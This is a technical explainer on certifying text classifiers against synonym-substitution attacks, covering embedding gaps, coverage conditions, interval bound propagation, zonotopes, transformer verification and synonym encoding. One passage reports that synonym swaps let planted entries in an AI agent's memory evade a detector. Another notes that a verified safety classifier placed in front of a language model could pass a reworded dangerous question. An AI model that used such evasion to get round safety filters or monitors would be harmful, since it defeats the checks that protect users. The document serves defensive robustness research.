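R_inv is the largest distance that a harmless edit moves the vector, and R_sig is the smallest distance that a meaning-changing edit moves it. The selective gap, Δ², is R_sig² − R_inv², so it can be negative despite the notation. A positive gap means that every meaning-changing edit on the list moves the vector further than every harmless one.

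The following distances are invented, but they show how the calculation works for "a dull but honest film".

| Altered text | Meaning | Distance | Distance squared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dull but honest movie | kept | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.995 |
| a tedious but honest film | kept | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.969 |
| a dull but dishonest film | changed | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.955 |
| a gripping but honest film | changed | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.899 |

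Here R_inv² is 0.0625 and R_sig² is 0.0900, so the gap is 0.0275. A similarity threshold of 0.96 would accept both rewordings and reject both changes of meaning. Adding "an honest film, though it drags" to the harmless edits, at a distance of 0.40, would raise R_inv² to 0.16 and lower the gap to −0.07. The new paraphrase has a similarity of 0.92, lower than that of the "dishonest" version, so no threshold can sort the edits correctly. Adding texts to either list can never widen the gap, because R_inv is the largest distance among the harmless edits and R_sig is the smallest among the changes of meaning. How convincing a positive gap is therefore depends on how well the lists cover the possible edits.

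R_inv also applies to search systems that compare a query with stored documents. For any document vector of length 1, replacing the query with a listed rewording changes the similarity score by at most R_inv. In the example without the added paraphrase, R_inv is 0.25, so a document that clears the search threshold by 0.30 will still clear it after any listed rewording, but one that clears it by 0.10 might not. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the query moves directly away from the document. A movement at right angles to the document's vector would not change the score.

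### How often the gap is positive

Koomullil measured the gap for 209 short questions from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and a panel of three language models checked them. The gap was positive for only 30% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 20% with an open-weights encoder. Restructuring a short question while keeping its meaning often moves its vector further than inserting "not" does.

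Synonym swaps were easier to separate from meaning-changing edits than heavier rewording was. When the harmless list contained only synonym swaps, the OpenAI encoder had a positive gap for 91% of the questions against changed names and for 84% against negations. Against all the meaning-changing edits together, the figure fell to 53%. Altered details, such as a different date or number, probably account for most of the fall, since they were the hardest changes to separate from harmless rewording. Koomullil describes this breakdown as exploratory because it was not part of the registered plan. It supports the view that synonym swaps move a representation relatively little, but a changed date may move it even less.

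The results look much better for longer texts. Across 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the gap was positive for all 64 with the OpenAI encoder and for 63 with the other. The median gap with the OpenAI encoder was 0.39, so for at least half of the paragraphs even the nearest meaning-changing edit had a similarity of about 0.8 or less to the original. Changing one date would hardly move a whole paragraph's vector that far, so the edits were probably more extensive, and the result may not hold against an attacker who changes only one word.

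A positive gap also doesn't keep search results stable. With the same encoder and paragraphs, rewording changed which ten documents the search returned 63% of the time. The gap compares harmless edits with harmful ones, but search results depend on how close the competing documents are to one another.

### Too far for a certificate, too near for a detector

A synonym that moves the input's embedding a long way can take it outside S(x), the region on which the defence trained or certified the model. The coverage condition then fails, because it requires the embedding of every text in T(x) to lie inside S(x).

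If a synonym hardly moves the input's representation, a similarity score hardly changes, so the defender can't tell from the score that the wording has changed. This matters when the exact words affect what happens next, for example when "compelling" becomes "unconvincing" or when a filter looks for particular phrases. It also affects detectors that depend on the score itself. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) found that synonym swaps let planted entries in an AI agent's memory evade detection, while the agent still retrieved them almost as often.

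A single synonym swap can move a vector outside the certified region while barely changing its similarity score. Even the corners of the cubes that Casadio and colleagues certified in 30 dimensions were only 0.027 from the centre. If vectors in a 30-dimensional space had length 1, a synonym that moved the vector by 0.1 would put it nearly four times as far from the centre as those corners. Its cosine similarity to the original would still be 0.995, well above the thresholds that many attacks use as filters. Training the encoder so that synonyms move the vector less would bring the altered text closer to the certified cube, but it would also make the change even harder to detect from the similarity score.

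## When a guarantee about vectors covers text

A certificate about vectors protects texts by way of a short argument:

1. The model gives the same output at every point of S(x).
2. The embedding of every text in T(x) lies inside S(x).
3. Therefore the model gives the same output for every text in T(x).

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise. Verifiers prove the first premise, and few people dispute their proofs. Most disagreement is about the second, the coverage condition. It depends on the synonym sets, the tokeniser and the embedding, so a stronger proof about S(x) does not help establish it.

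This argument proves only that the output stays the same. If the model mislabels x and the synonyms preserve the correct label, the argument also proves that the model mislabels every text in T(x).

### Meeting the coverage condition

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, prove that a model which is constant on a ball of vectors is also constant on the texts that embed inside the ball. The theorem does not require the ball to contain any text other than the original, and if it contains no others, the theorem still holds but protects against no substitution. A guarantee against an attacker has to start from the substitutions the attacker can make and then show that the ball contains the embeddings of the resulting texts.

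One way to ensure this is to define synonyms by distance. *S-GBT* (2026), a certification method for text classifiers, takes a word's synonyms to be its k nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in the embedding space, so a ball of that radius around the word contains all of them. However, a word's near neighbours can include its opposite, so these sets can contain words that are not synonyms.

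*Text-CRS* (2023) keeps the synonyms separate from the certified region. Its theorem rules out a successful synonym attack if the total change in the embeddings is smaller than the certified radius. The total is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all the coordinates. A defender can therefore check whether the guarantee covers a particular substitution.

*SAFER* (2020) avoids the coverage condition by defining certified robustness directly on T(x) rather than on vectors. But T(x) usually contains too many texts to check one by one.

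Many published certificates use regions that were not designed around words. In a survey of earlier methods, Casadio and colleagues list nine that give deterministic proofs for text. Five build their regions from changes to words or letters. The other four use balls of a chosen radius, and they include both of the methods for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise describes continuous perturbation as the standard model in earlier work on verifying transformers.

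A region can also cover some synonyms and miss others. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares the radii used for a small experimental classifier with the distances between word vectors. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word missing a letter. At 0.001 the region reaches only the closest synonyms, and at 0.005 it overlaps the range of synonym distances on a dataset of online comments. Because the attacker chooses the synonym, the radius must reach the most distant member of every synonym set to meet the coverage condition.

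### When the condition fails

If a synonym lies outside S(x), the argument does not cover it, but the model may still label the resulting text correctly. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) look for the largest distance that a text's embedding can move in any direction without changing the label. Computing this maximal safe radius exactly is impractical, so they find a lower bound with a verifier and an upper bound with a search that replaces one word, then two, and so on until the label changes.

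In the paper's illustration, "odd" lies within the lower bound around "strange", so replacing "strange" with "odd" is provably safe. "Timeless" lies between the lower and upper bounds, so the method can neither guarantee that the swap is safe nor show that it changes the label.

For some IMDB reviews, La Malfa and colleagues found that the lower bound exceeded the diameter of the embedding space. An attacker could therefore replace any one word with any other, synonym or not, and the label would provably stay the same. The model was a simple convolutional network whose embeddings were learned from the classification task alone. The result is plausible for a long review, where a single word rarely determines the label, but it covers only one replacement.

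The first premise can also fail when no text is at risk. As La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out, a ball may contain a vector that matches no word and that the model labels differently. This vector blocks the proof, although an attacker who can only submit text cannot use it. A model may therefore label every text in T(x) correctly and still have no certificate for a ball that covers T(x).

### An example with four words

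Suppose that a text consists of one word, that its embedding has only two coordinates, x and y, and that a classifier computes the score

0.2 − x + 1.5y

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The original word is positive and sits at (0, 0). It has two synonyms, A and B, and there is also a word with the opposite meaning.

| Word | Position | Distance from the original | Score | Classifier's answer |
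|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | positive |
| Synonym A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.3 | positive |
| Synonym B | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | −0.1 | negative |
| Opposite | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 | −0.15 | negative |

The predicted label changes across a straight line. The distance from the original word to that line is the word's score divided by the length of the coefficient vector, 0.2 / √(1² + 1.5²), or about 0.11. This is the largest radius that anyone could certify, and both synonyms lie far outside it. Synonym A keeps the original label and has a higher score than the original word, while synonym B flips to negative, which is a real error. The certificate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which synonym causes the error.

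Suppose the defender trains a new classifier to be constant on a ball of radius 1, which is just large enough to reach A. The ball also contains B and the opposite word, which is closer to the original than either synonym. A correct classifier must label the opposite word "negative", so no correct classifier can be constant on this ball, however it is trained or verified.

The smallest axis-aligned box containing the original and both synonyms runs from 0 to 0.8 in x and from 0 to 0.6 in y, so it still includes the opposite word. The triangle with corners at the original, A and B excludes it. At x = 0.5 the triangle's lower edge is at y = 0.17, and the opposite word is below that, at y = 0.1. The classifier with the score 0.1 − x + 3y gets all four words right, giving 0.1 for the original, 1.1 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.1 for the opposite word. Because the score is linear and positive at all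 three corners, it is positive throughout the triangle, which proves both synonyms safe.

Yet the largest certifiable ball around the original word has a radius of only 0.03 for this second classifier, compared with 0.11 for the first. Ranking the two by certified radius would put the first classifier ahead, even though it fails on a synonym.

The triangle is the convex hull of the permitted words. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) proposes convex hulls, arguing that balls and boxes are "not inclusive enough or unnecessarily large". But a hull can also include too much. If the opposite word had been at (0.5, 0.3), it would have been inside the triangle, and any classifier that gave the whole triangle one label would have misclassified at least one word.

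### Several substitutions at once

An attacker who changes several words moves the whole text further. The embedding of a text is its token embeddings placed end to end, so each word has its own block of coordinates. If k substitutions move their words by distances d1, …, dk, the whole text moves by

√(d1² + … + dk²)

in the ℓ2 norm, which is d√k when every distance is d. Suppose that each swap moves a word by 0.6 and that the certified radius is 1. Two swaps move the text by 0.85, which is inside the region, but three move it by 1.04, which is outside. The number of swaps that a certificate covers grows with the square of its radius, so doubling the radius covers about four times as many.

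The same formula lets a defender check the coverage condition without listing every text in T(x). The defender finds the most distant synonym at each position and combines the distances. If the text with all of these synonyms lies inside the ball, so does every other text in T(x). In an earlier example, ten replaceable words with eight synonyms each gave 3.5 billion texts, but this check needs only 80 distances. The check assumes that every synonym has the same number of tokens as the word it replaces.

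Other norms treat repeated swaps differently. In the ℓ1 norm that *Text-CRS* uses, the distances add up, so k swaps of distance d each move the text by kd. In the ℓ∞ norm, the total is the largest single change, so the number of swaps doesn't affect coverage. An ℓ∞ ball therefore lets every word move at once, which *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* contrasts with a substitution at one position. If the attacker may change only a few words, most of that region is unnecessary and makes the proof harder to obtain.

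### Regions behind an encoder

The check with 80 distances works because a token has the same embedding in every text and different words occupy different coordinates. Neither is true deeper in a network, where the layers have already combined the words.

Some certificates apply only to a model's internal activations. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies circuits, the parts of a transformer that carry out a particular task. One of its aims is to prove that a circuit's decision stays stable when the activations at a chosen internal point move anywhere within an ℓ∞ ball. The paper does not claim to verify whole language models. To turn such a result into a guarantee about text, a defender would also have to prove that the earlier layers map every text in T(x) to activations inside the ball. The defender can check this directly if there are only 28 texts, but for billions they need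 a bound on how far changing the words can move the activations.

The same problem arises for a classifier on top of a sentence encoder. Gowda shows that if no single synonym swap moves the encoder's vector by more than ε_syn, then r swaps move it by at most r × ε_syn. The proof follows from making the swaps one at a time and adding up the distances (the triangle inequality). The bound grows with r instead of √r because all the movements now share the same coordinates and might point in the same direction. They may also partly cancel, so the true distance can be much smaller than the bound.

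If a defender has certified the classifier within a radius of 0.3, and each synonym swap moves the embedding by at most ε_syn = 0.1, the certificate covers any three swaps. This limit must also hold for swaps in text that has already been altered, because the proof adds up the movement one swap at a time. Gowda assumes such a limit to show how synonyms evade a detector. A defender would have to prove it, because measuring a sample of swaps gives only a lower bound on the largest movement.

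*REaaS* (2023), short for "robust encoder as a service", divides this work between a provider, which runs the encoder, and clients, which build classifiers on the vectors it returns. A client certifies its classifier within some radius in the space of vectors and sends that radius to the provider, which converts it into a radius for the input. For text, this input radius is the largest number of words that an attacker can replace with synonyms without changing the label, which is much easier to interpret than a distance between vectors. The provider has to base the conversion on a proven upper limit on how far replacements can move the vector. If it instead searched for the worst replacements and missed some, it would overstate how many words can safely be replaced.

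### The trade-off between provable and useful regions

Casadio and colleagues verify the small classifier on top of the encoder, but not the encoder itself. They then estimate coverage by counting how many altered sentences fall inside the regions. Their study is the fullest measurement of the embedding gap, and covers two tasks in which a chatbot needs to recognise a particular kind of question.

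R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 sentences. In half of them, the user asks, or might be asking, whether they are talking to a machine, which a chatbot may have a legal duty to disclose. The medical dataset contains 2,917 questions from Reddit, 1,417 of them medical. The first experiments used a 22-million-parameter version of Sentence-BERT as the encoder. The classifier had a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without special training, it was 93.57% accurate on new robot questions and 94.49% accurate on new medical ones.

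Casadio and colleagues report two percentages for each kind of region. Verifiability is the share of regions on which a verifier proves that the classifier always gives the right answer. Generalisability is the share of altered sentences, 144,500 for the robot data and 11,209 for the medical data, whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. The table gives both percentages for the ordinary classifier, with ERAN as the verifier.

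| Region | Robot: proved | Robot: sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| One box around the whole class | 0.00 | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 |
| Boxes around word-level edits | 1.80 | 47.67 | – | – |
| Boxes around rewordings | – | – | 50.09 | 28.74 |

Making the sides of the small, nearly empty cubes ten times as long multiplies their volume by 10^30. The larger cubes contain a fair share of the sentences, but ERAN can prove hardly any of these cubes safe. The single box, which Casadio and colleagues shrank until it contained no training sentence from the other class, contains the most sentences but has not been proved safe.

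The last two rows come from regions that follow the language more closely. Casadio and colleagues altered each question several times and embedded the results. They then rotated the data so that the sides of a box would follow the directions in which the sentences varied most, and drew the smallest box around each question's altered versions. The medical boxes contain about the same share of altered sentences as the larger cubes, but ERAN proved ten times as many of the boxes safe, even though they have on average 200 times the volume of those cubes. The boxes are wide in the directions in which rewording moves a sentence and thin in the others, where extra width would only make the proof harder.

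Part of the boxes' advantage comes from ERAN's loose bounds. Marabou, the more precise verifier, verified 37.96% of the larger medical cubes and 61.57% of the boxes, a much smaller difference than with ERAN. On the robot questions it verified 1.79% of the cubes and 11.69% of the boxes, so shape still mattered, but most regions remained unverified.

Adversarial training inside the boxes raised the share that Marabou could prove from 11.69% to 45.12% for the robot questions and from 61.57% to 82.24% for the medical ones. Accuracy on new questions fell by about one percentage point in each case. Simply adding the altered medical questions to the training data lowered the share of medical boxes proved to 38.22%. Ordinary training on extra sentences teaches the classifier the right answer at those points, but Marabou can prove a box only if the classifier is right everywhere inside it.

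The choice of verifier made an even larger difference than the training. On the same medical classifier and the same boxes, the proved share was 88.41% with αβ-CROWN, 82.24% with Marabou, 57.36% with ERAN and 29.10% with CORA. Marabou is complete, meaning that it should settle every case given enough time, so it presumably ran out of time on some of the boxes that αβ-CROWN proved. CORA's share rose to 55.73% when it used zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that fit a set of points more tightly than a box. The complete verifiers do not support zonotopes, so nobody knows how well zonotopes would do with a better verifier than CORA.

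### Counting only the proved regions

The generalisability figures in the table count sentences in all regions, including those a verifier had not proved anything about. A guarantee covers a sentence only if the sentence lies inside a region and a verifier has proved that region. A later experiment by Casadio and colleagues therefore counted only sentences inside boxes that Marabou had proved. The experiment used the chatbot Vicuna to reword the questions and discarded altered sentences whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. In the best results, proved boxes contained 70.6% of the altered medical sentences and 21.65% of the altered robot sentences.

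These figures are close to the shares of boxes proved (73.47% and 21.89%), probably because the boxes and the test seem to have used the same pool of altered sentences. Each box contains the sentences it was drawn around, so proving the box automatically counts them as covered. If so, the result shows how many known rewordings have a guarantee, and an attacker's new rewording could easily fall outside the boxes. The earlier medical test included kinds of edits that were not used to draw the boxes, and only 28.74% of its sentences fell inside, even counting unproved boxes.

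A more capable encoder can make certification harder, because the larger encoders in the study spread the rewordings over regions of far greater volume. With the largest, at 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou verified at most 24.92% of the medical boxes.

None of these percentages measures coverage of a synonym substitution set. The word-level edits delete or repeat a word, change the word order, tense or number, or add a negation. Casadio and colleagues left out synonyms because they expected the rewordings to include them, but the altered robot sentences used for the table included no rewordings. Boxes contained 47.67% of those sentences, and the share for synonym swaps could be higher or lower.

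Negation shows how much the choice of edits depends on the task. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity, so the correct label stays the same. Adding "not" to a film review would usually reverse the correct label. For the medical data, Casadio and colleagues say they excluded negation because it can make the label ambiguous, although a footnote lists it among the edits for that dataset.

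### Sentences of the wrong class inside a region

Regions built from real data can also contain text that doesn't belong, like the opposite word in the two-dimensional example. Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. A region can have a valid proof and still contain such a sentence, because the proof shows only that the classifier gives everything in the region the same label, which is provably wrong for that sentence.

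They embedded altered versions of sentences from the other class and checked whether any fell inside the proved boxes. At most three of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained one on the robot data, and none did on the medical data. One of these sentences was "You a chump", an altered form of "Are you a chump?", which is worded much like a question about being a robot but doesn't ask for disclosure.

The low figure is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The other class consisted of everything that was not a robot or medical question, and most such sentences have little in common with the ones inside the boxes. Nobody searched for the smallest changes that would turn a robot question into something else, though the resulting sentences are the most likely to end up in the wrong box.

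The altered sentences used to draw a box can also belong to the wrong class. Two annotators compared 290 of them with the originals. For rewordings of robot questions, one annotator judged that the label still applied in 78% of cases and the other in 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones. Both thought one rewording was close in meaning to its original but no longer had the same label. The original asked whether a computer that feels emotions would make "you" a computer or a human, and the rewording asked whether it would make "it" a machine or a person. Drawing a box around such a sentence makes the specification wrong, so the verifier proves the wrong property.

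When a sentence falls inside a verified region where it doesn't belong, the harm depends on what the region is for. Casadio and colleagues propose placing a small verified classifier in front of a large language model, because even the best verifiers can handle only tens of millions of parameters. If the classifier's regions mark questions that need special handling, a stray sentence leads to an unnecessary refusal or disclosure. If they mark questions that are safe to answer freely, the classifier will provably label a dangerous question inside one of them as safe and let it through.

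## Guarantees that enclose or merge the synonyms

A defender who picks a radius first must then check whether the synonyms lie inside it. A region built from the synonym sets doesn't need this check, because it contains the synonyms by construction. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) built such regions for small text classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, and reported that these were the first models provably robust to every combination of permitted synonyms. Another approach replaces all the synonyms in a group with a single word before the model reads the text, so swapping one for another doesn't change the model's input.

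### Interval bounds, layer by layer

Jia and colleagues draw a box around the vectors of each word and its synonyms. If φ(w)_j is the j-th coordinate of the vector for word w, the box at position i has these limits:

ℓ_ij = the minimum of φ(w)_j over the original word and its synonyms

u_ij = the maximum of φ(w)_j over the same words

Every position has its own box, so the region contains every text in T(x), however many words the attacker changes. If a text has ten replaceable words with eight synonyms each, computing their boxes requires only 90 word vectors, including those of the original words. For the IMDB reviews in the study, the median size of T(x) was 10^31 and the largest was 10^271.

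Interval bound propagation (IBP) then carries the limits through the network one operation at a time. A linear layer computes numbers of the form z = b + a1v1 + … + amvm. A positive weight makes its smallest contribution when its input is at the lower limit, and a negative weight when its input is at the upper limit. In terms of the middle of the box and its half-widths, this gives

μ = b + Σ a_j (ℓ_j + u_j) / 2

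r = Σ |a_j| (u_j − ℓ_j) / 2

and z lies between μ − r and μ + r.

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies it to both limits of an interval. For example, an interval from −0.6 to 1.1 becomes one from 0 to 1.1.

Attention takes more work. An attention layer scores how relevant each word is to another by multiplying their vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, and here both vectors are uncertain. The extreme values of a product of two intervals always occur at their end points, so IBP computes the four possible products, keeps the smallest and largest, and adds these up over the coordinates. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The weight of word c is greatest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

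upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓ_j)), summed over all j other than c

The lower limit swaps the roles of u and ℓ. Finally, the layer multiplies each weight by that word's value vector and adds the results, and IBP bounds this step with the same rule for products.

If a positive review has a lower limit above zero on its final score, the classifier provably calls every text in T(x) positive. Because each step is an ordinary computation with a gradient, Jia and colleagues could also train on the bounds. Their training objective is

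(1 − κ) × the ordinary loss + κ × the upper limit on the loss

where κ sets how much the worst case counts. They began with boxes of zero size and enlarged them gradually. When they trained a convolutional network on full-size boxes from the start, its certified accuracy was five percentage points lower.

### Certified accuracy in 2019

Each word's synonym set came from its eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, subject to a distance limit. At test time a language model also removed replacements that made the text much less likely. Jia and colleagues tested three classifiers on IMDB reviews: one that averaged the word vectors, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). They tested another two on SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only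 the second sentence.

For each model, the table gives the accuracy under a genetic attack, which searches for harmful combinations of synonyms, and the percentage of texts that IBP proved safe. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. "Extra data" means ordinary training with four randomly altered copies of each text added.

| Model | Ordinary training: attacked / proved | Extra data: attacked / proved | IBP training: attacked / proved |
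|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, summed vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

IBP training made models far more robust on the long reviews in IMDB. For the attention model on SNLI, it raised accuracy under attack by only three points over training with extra data, but increased the share of texts with a proof of robustness from 1.4% to 72.4%. IBP yielded almost no proofs for models trained in other ways, even where the attack had failed. A defender who wants these proofs therefore has to train a model for them and cannot expect to get them for an existing model.

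Models trained for the guarantee were less accurate on unaltered text. The convolutional network fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB, and the SNLI model with summed vectors fell from 83% to 79%. The robust IMDB network reached only 86% on its own training data, so poor generalisation does not fully explain the drop. Making the network deeper or wider did not help.

IBP checked the certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews. The model's remaining errors were also less troubling than those of the other models. The attack usually either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed altogether. The model had been more than 70% confident of the correct label before only 14% of the successful attacks, compared with 92% for the ordinary model.

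### Corners that are not words

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how a box can make a proof fail. With the score 0.2 − x + 1.5y, the original word at (0, 0) and synonym A at (0.8, 0.6) both have positive scores, 0.2 and 0.3. The box around them runs from 0 to 0.8 in x and from 0 to 0.6 in y. IBP computes μ = 0.25 and r = 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, which gives a range from −0.6 to 1.1. The proof fails because the lower bound is negative. That bound is the score at (0.8, 0), a corner that combines A's x with the original word's y and where there is no word.

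IBP loses information in a similar way at attention layers. Suppose a layer reads two words, one with a score between 1 and 2 and the other with a score between 0 and 1. Softmax gives the first word a weight between 0.50 and 0.88 and the second a weight between 0.12 and 0.50. If both words have the value 1, the output must be 1, because the weights always sum to 1. But IBP adds the lower limits and the upper limits separately, so it returns a range from 0.62 to 1.38.

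Jia and colleagues reduced the problem at the input by adding a learned layer that transforms each word's vector before IBP draws the box. In the example, rotating the axes so that one ran from the original word to A would shrink the box to the line between the two words. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, no convolutional network they trained exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data. Training also shrank the boxes by moving synonyms closer together.

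### Hulls and zonotopes

The convex hull of the original word and A is the line segment between them, so it excludes the troublesome corner. For a linear score, checking the words themselves is enough. But after the first ReLU, the set of possible vectors is no longer the hull of the transformed words. Once attention has mixed the words, the verifier also has to account for their combinations, which are usually far too many to list.

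A zonotope is a compromise between a box and a hull. It consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point reached by adding to the centre any multiple between −1 and 1 of each generator. The line from the original word to A is a zonotope with the centre (0.4, 0.3) and one generator, also (0.4, 0.3):

(x, y) = (0.4, 0.3) + e × (0.4, 0.3), with e between −1 and 1

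Substituting this into the score gives 0.25 − 0.4e + 0.45e, or 0.25 + 0.05e, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.3, exactly the scores of the two words. IBP added 0.4 and 0.45 because it treats x and y as independent, whereas the zonotope uses the same e for both, so the two terms mostly cancel. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an extreme case where two dimensions of a zonotope cancel completely and the output is provably zero.

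A zonotope can also enclose three words, but it must be symmetric about its centre, so it cannot match a triangle. Adding synonym B at (0.6, 0.2) requires a parallelogram with an extra corner at (0.2, 0.4). For the second classifier in the earlier example, 0.1 − x + 3y, the lowest score in this parallelogram is 0.1, and this proves that all three words are safe, whereas the box gives a lower bound of −0.7.

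*PaRoT* (2020) points out that zonotopes pass through linear layers without added error but can require much more computation than boxes. A box needs two numbers for each quantity in the network, while a zonotope needs a centre and one number for every generator. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative also bends the shape, so the verifier has to enclose the result in a larger zonotope, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates. Each enclosure can add a generator, and deep networks contain many such ReLUs.

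### How far these proofs reach into transformers

Transformers multiply uncertain vectors together in every attention layer, so certifying them requires bounds for products and softmax as well as for ReLUs. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) developed these bounds for zonotopes and certified transformers on long texts in which any word could change to any of its synonyms. Checking the combinations individually would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. For balls around the embeddings, the paper reports certified radii 28 times as large on average as those of the best earlier method, which suggests that much of a transformer's apparent fragility can come from loose bounds.

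The models in this research remain small. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) used classifiers of up to six layers and 512 hidden dimensions, and TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. The paper's standard transformers left the variance out of the normalisation step. The method encloses each product in attention between planes. Two planes are valid upper bounds, and each is tighter in some places, so the verifier uses a weighted average of the two and adjusts the weights until the proof succeeds or it gives up. For six-layer models, the largest radius it could certify was up to 3.6 times that of the method it built on. However, the certified regions were balls around one word at a time, not boxes or hulls around synonym sets, so a defender would still have to check that the balls contained the synonyms.

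*S-GBT* is designed to tighten certificates by limiting curvature, which is how quickly a model's sensitivity changes as its input moves. Its bound on the output has one term that grows with the size of the movement and another that grows with the square of that size. Training a model to keep both terms small raised certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods.

For a single attention head, a verifier can skip the enclosing shape altogether. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows how to find the exact worst case over a list of synonyms. Let s_j be the attention score of word j, and h_j the value it contributes to the output being checked. The head's output is

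Σ exp(s_j) h_j / Σ exp(s_j)

and it exceeds some level λ exactly when

Σ exp(s_j) (h_j − λ) > 0

If the verifier fixes the query, the word at the position where the head's output is being computed, each term in the sum depends on only one word. The verifier can then choose the worst synonym at each position separately. It adjusts λ until the largest possible sum is zero, and repeats the calculation for every synonym of the query. For ten words with nine options each, the whole calculation needs fewer than 800 attention scores to cover 3.5 billion possible texts.

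The same problem over boxes is NP-hard when the query can vary, even with only two words, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Ataei concludes that the discreteness of words is not what makes certification hard, although researchers often move to continuous regions to avoid searching over words. But the exact method works only for a single head. The next layer combines many heads, whose worst cases may require different synonyms, and its input vectors no longer come from a short list.

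Ataei also tested a certificate for continuous movements on every head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of standard methods that propagate linear bounds. These tests moved each head's input vectors and did not substitute words, so they give no synonym guarantee for GPT-2 as a whole.

### One code for each cluster

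Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, change the input text instead of computing bounds. Their Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) groups the vocabulary into clusters of synonyms and replaces each word with its cluster's code, usually the most common word in the cluster. If "dull" and "tedious" share the code "dull", and "film" and "movie" share the code "film", then the model receives "a dull but honest film" for all four combinations of these words, including "a tedious but honest movie".

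The proof is that two texts with the same encoding give the model the same input, so it produces the same output. This holds for any deterministic model, whatever its size or architecture, and needs no verifier. The region S(x) shrinks to a single point. Differences in the number of tokens also disappear, because the encoder replaces the words before the tokeniser splits them.

To build the clusters, SEM goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the least, skipping any word that already has a code. For each remaining word, it looks up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 among counter-fitted vectors. If any of them have codes, the word takes the code of the closest neighbour that has one. Otherwise the word becomes a new code. SEM then gives the same code to any neighbours that still lack one. The developer trains the model on the encoded texts in the ordinary way.

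Wang and colleagues could apply this to BERT, for which they considered IBP impractical. Encoding lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 92.3% to 89.5%. Three synonym attacks reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to between 24.5% and 40.7%, but the encoded model's accuracy was 89.3% under each attack. The protection was less complete on Yahoo! Answers, where the model sorts questions into ten topics. Accuracy there was 76.2% on unaltered questions and about 67% under attack.

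SEM did better than IBP on recurrent networks and lost less accuracy on ordinary text. Without an attack, an LSTM on Yahoo! Answers was 51.2% accurate when trained with IBP and 69.0% accurate with SEM. But IBP was about five points more robust for convolutional networks on news articles.

### Several senses and long chains

SEM gives each word a fixed code, which stays the same even when the word's meaning changes between sentences. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of "substantial", which belongs to two synonym sets with related but different meanings. SEM has to put it in one cluster, so an attacker who replaces it with a synonym from the other set changes the code, and the guarantee no longer applies. SEM also merges the word with the others in its cluster, even in sentences where they mean something else.

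Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replaced 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words from the dictionary, and the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell by only 2.4%. I don't find this very reassuring, because a news article usually contains many clues to its topic and losing a few at random does little harm, whereas the verdict of a short review may depend on one adjective. The later results of Yang and colleagues are better evidence. SEM lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points on Yelp reviews with one to five stars, about as much as on IMDB, where the model makes a simpler choice between positive and negative. Merging words of different strength apparently did not make the star ratings much harder to predict.

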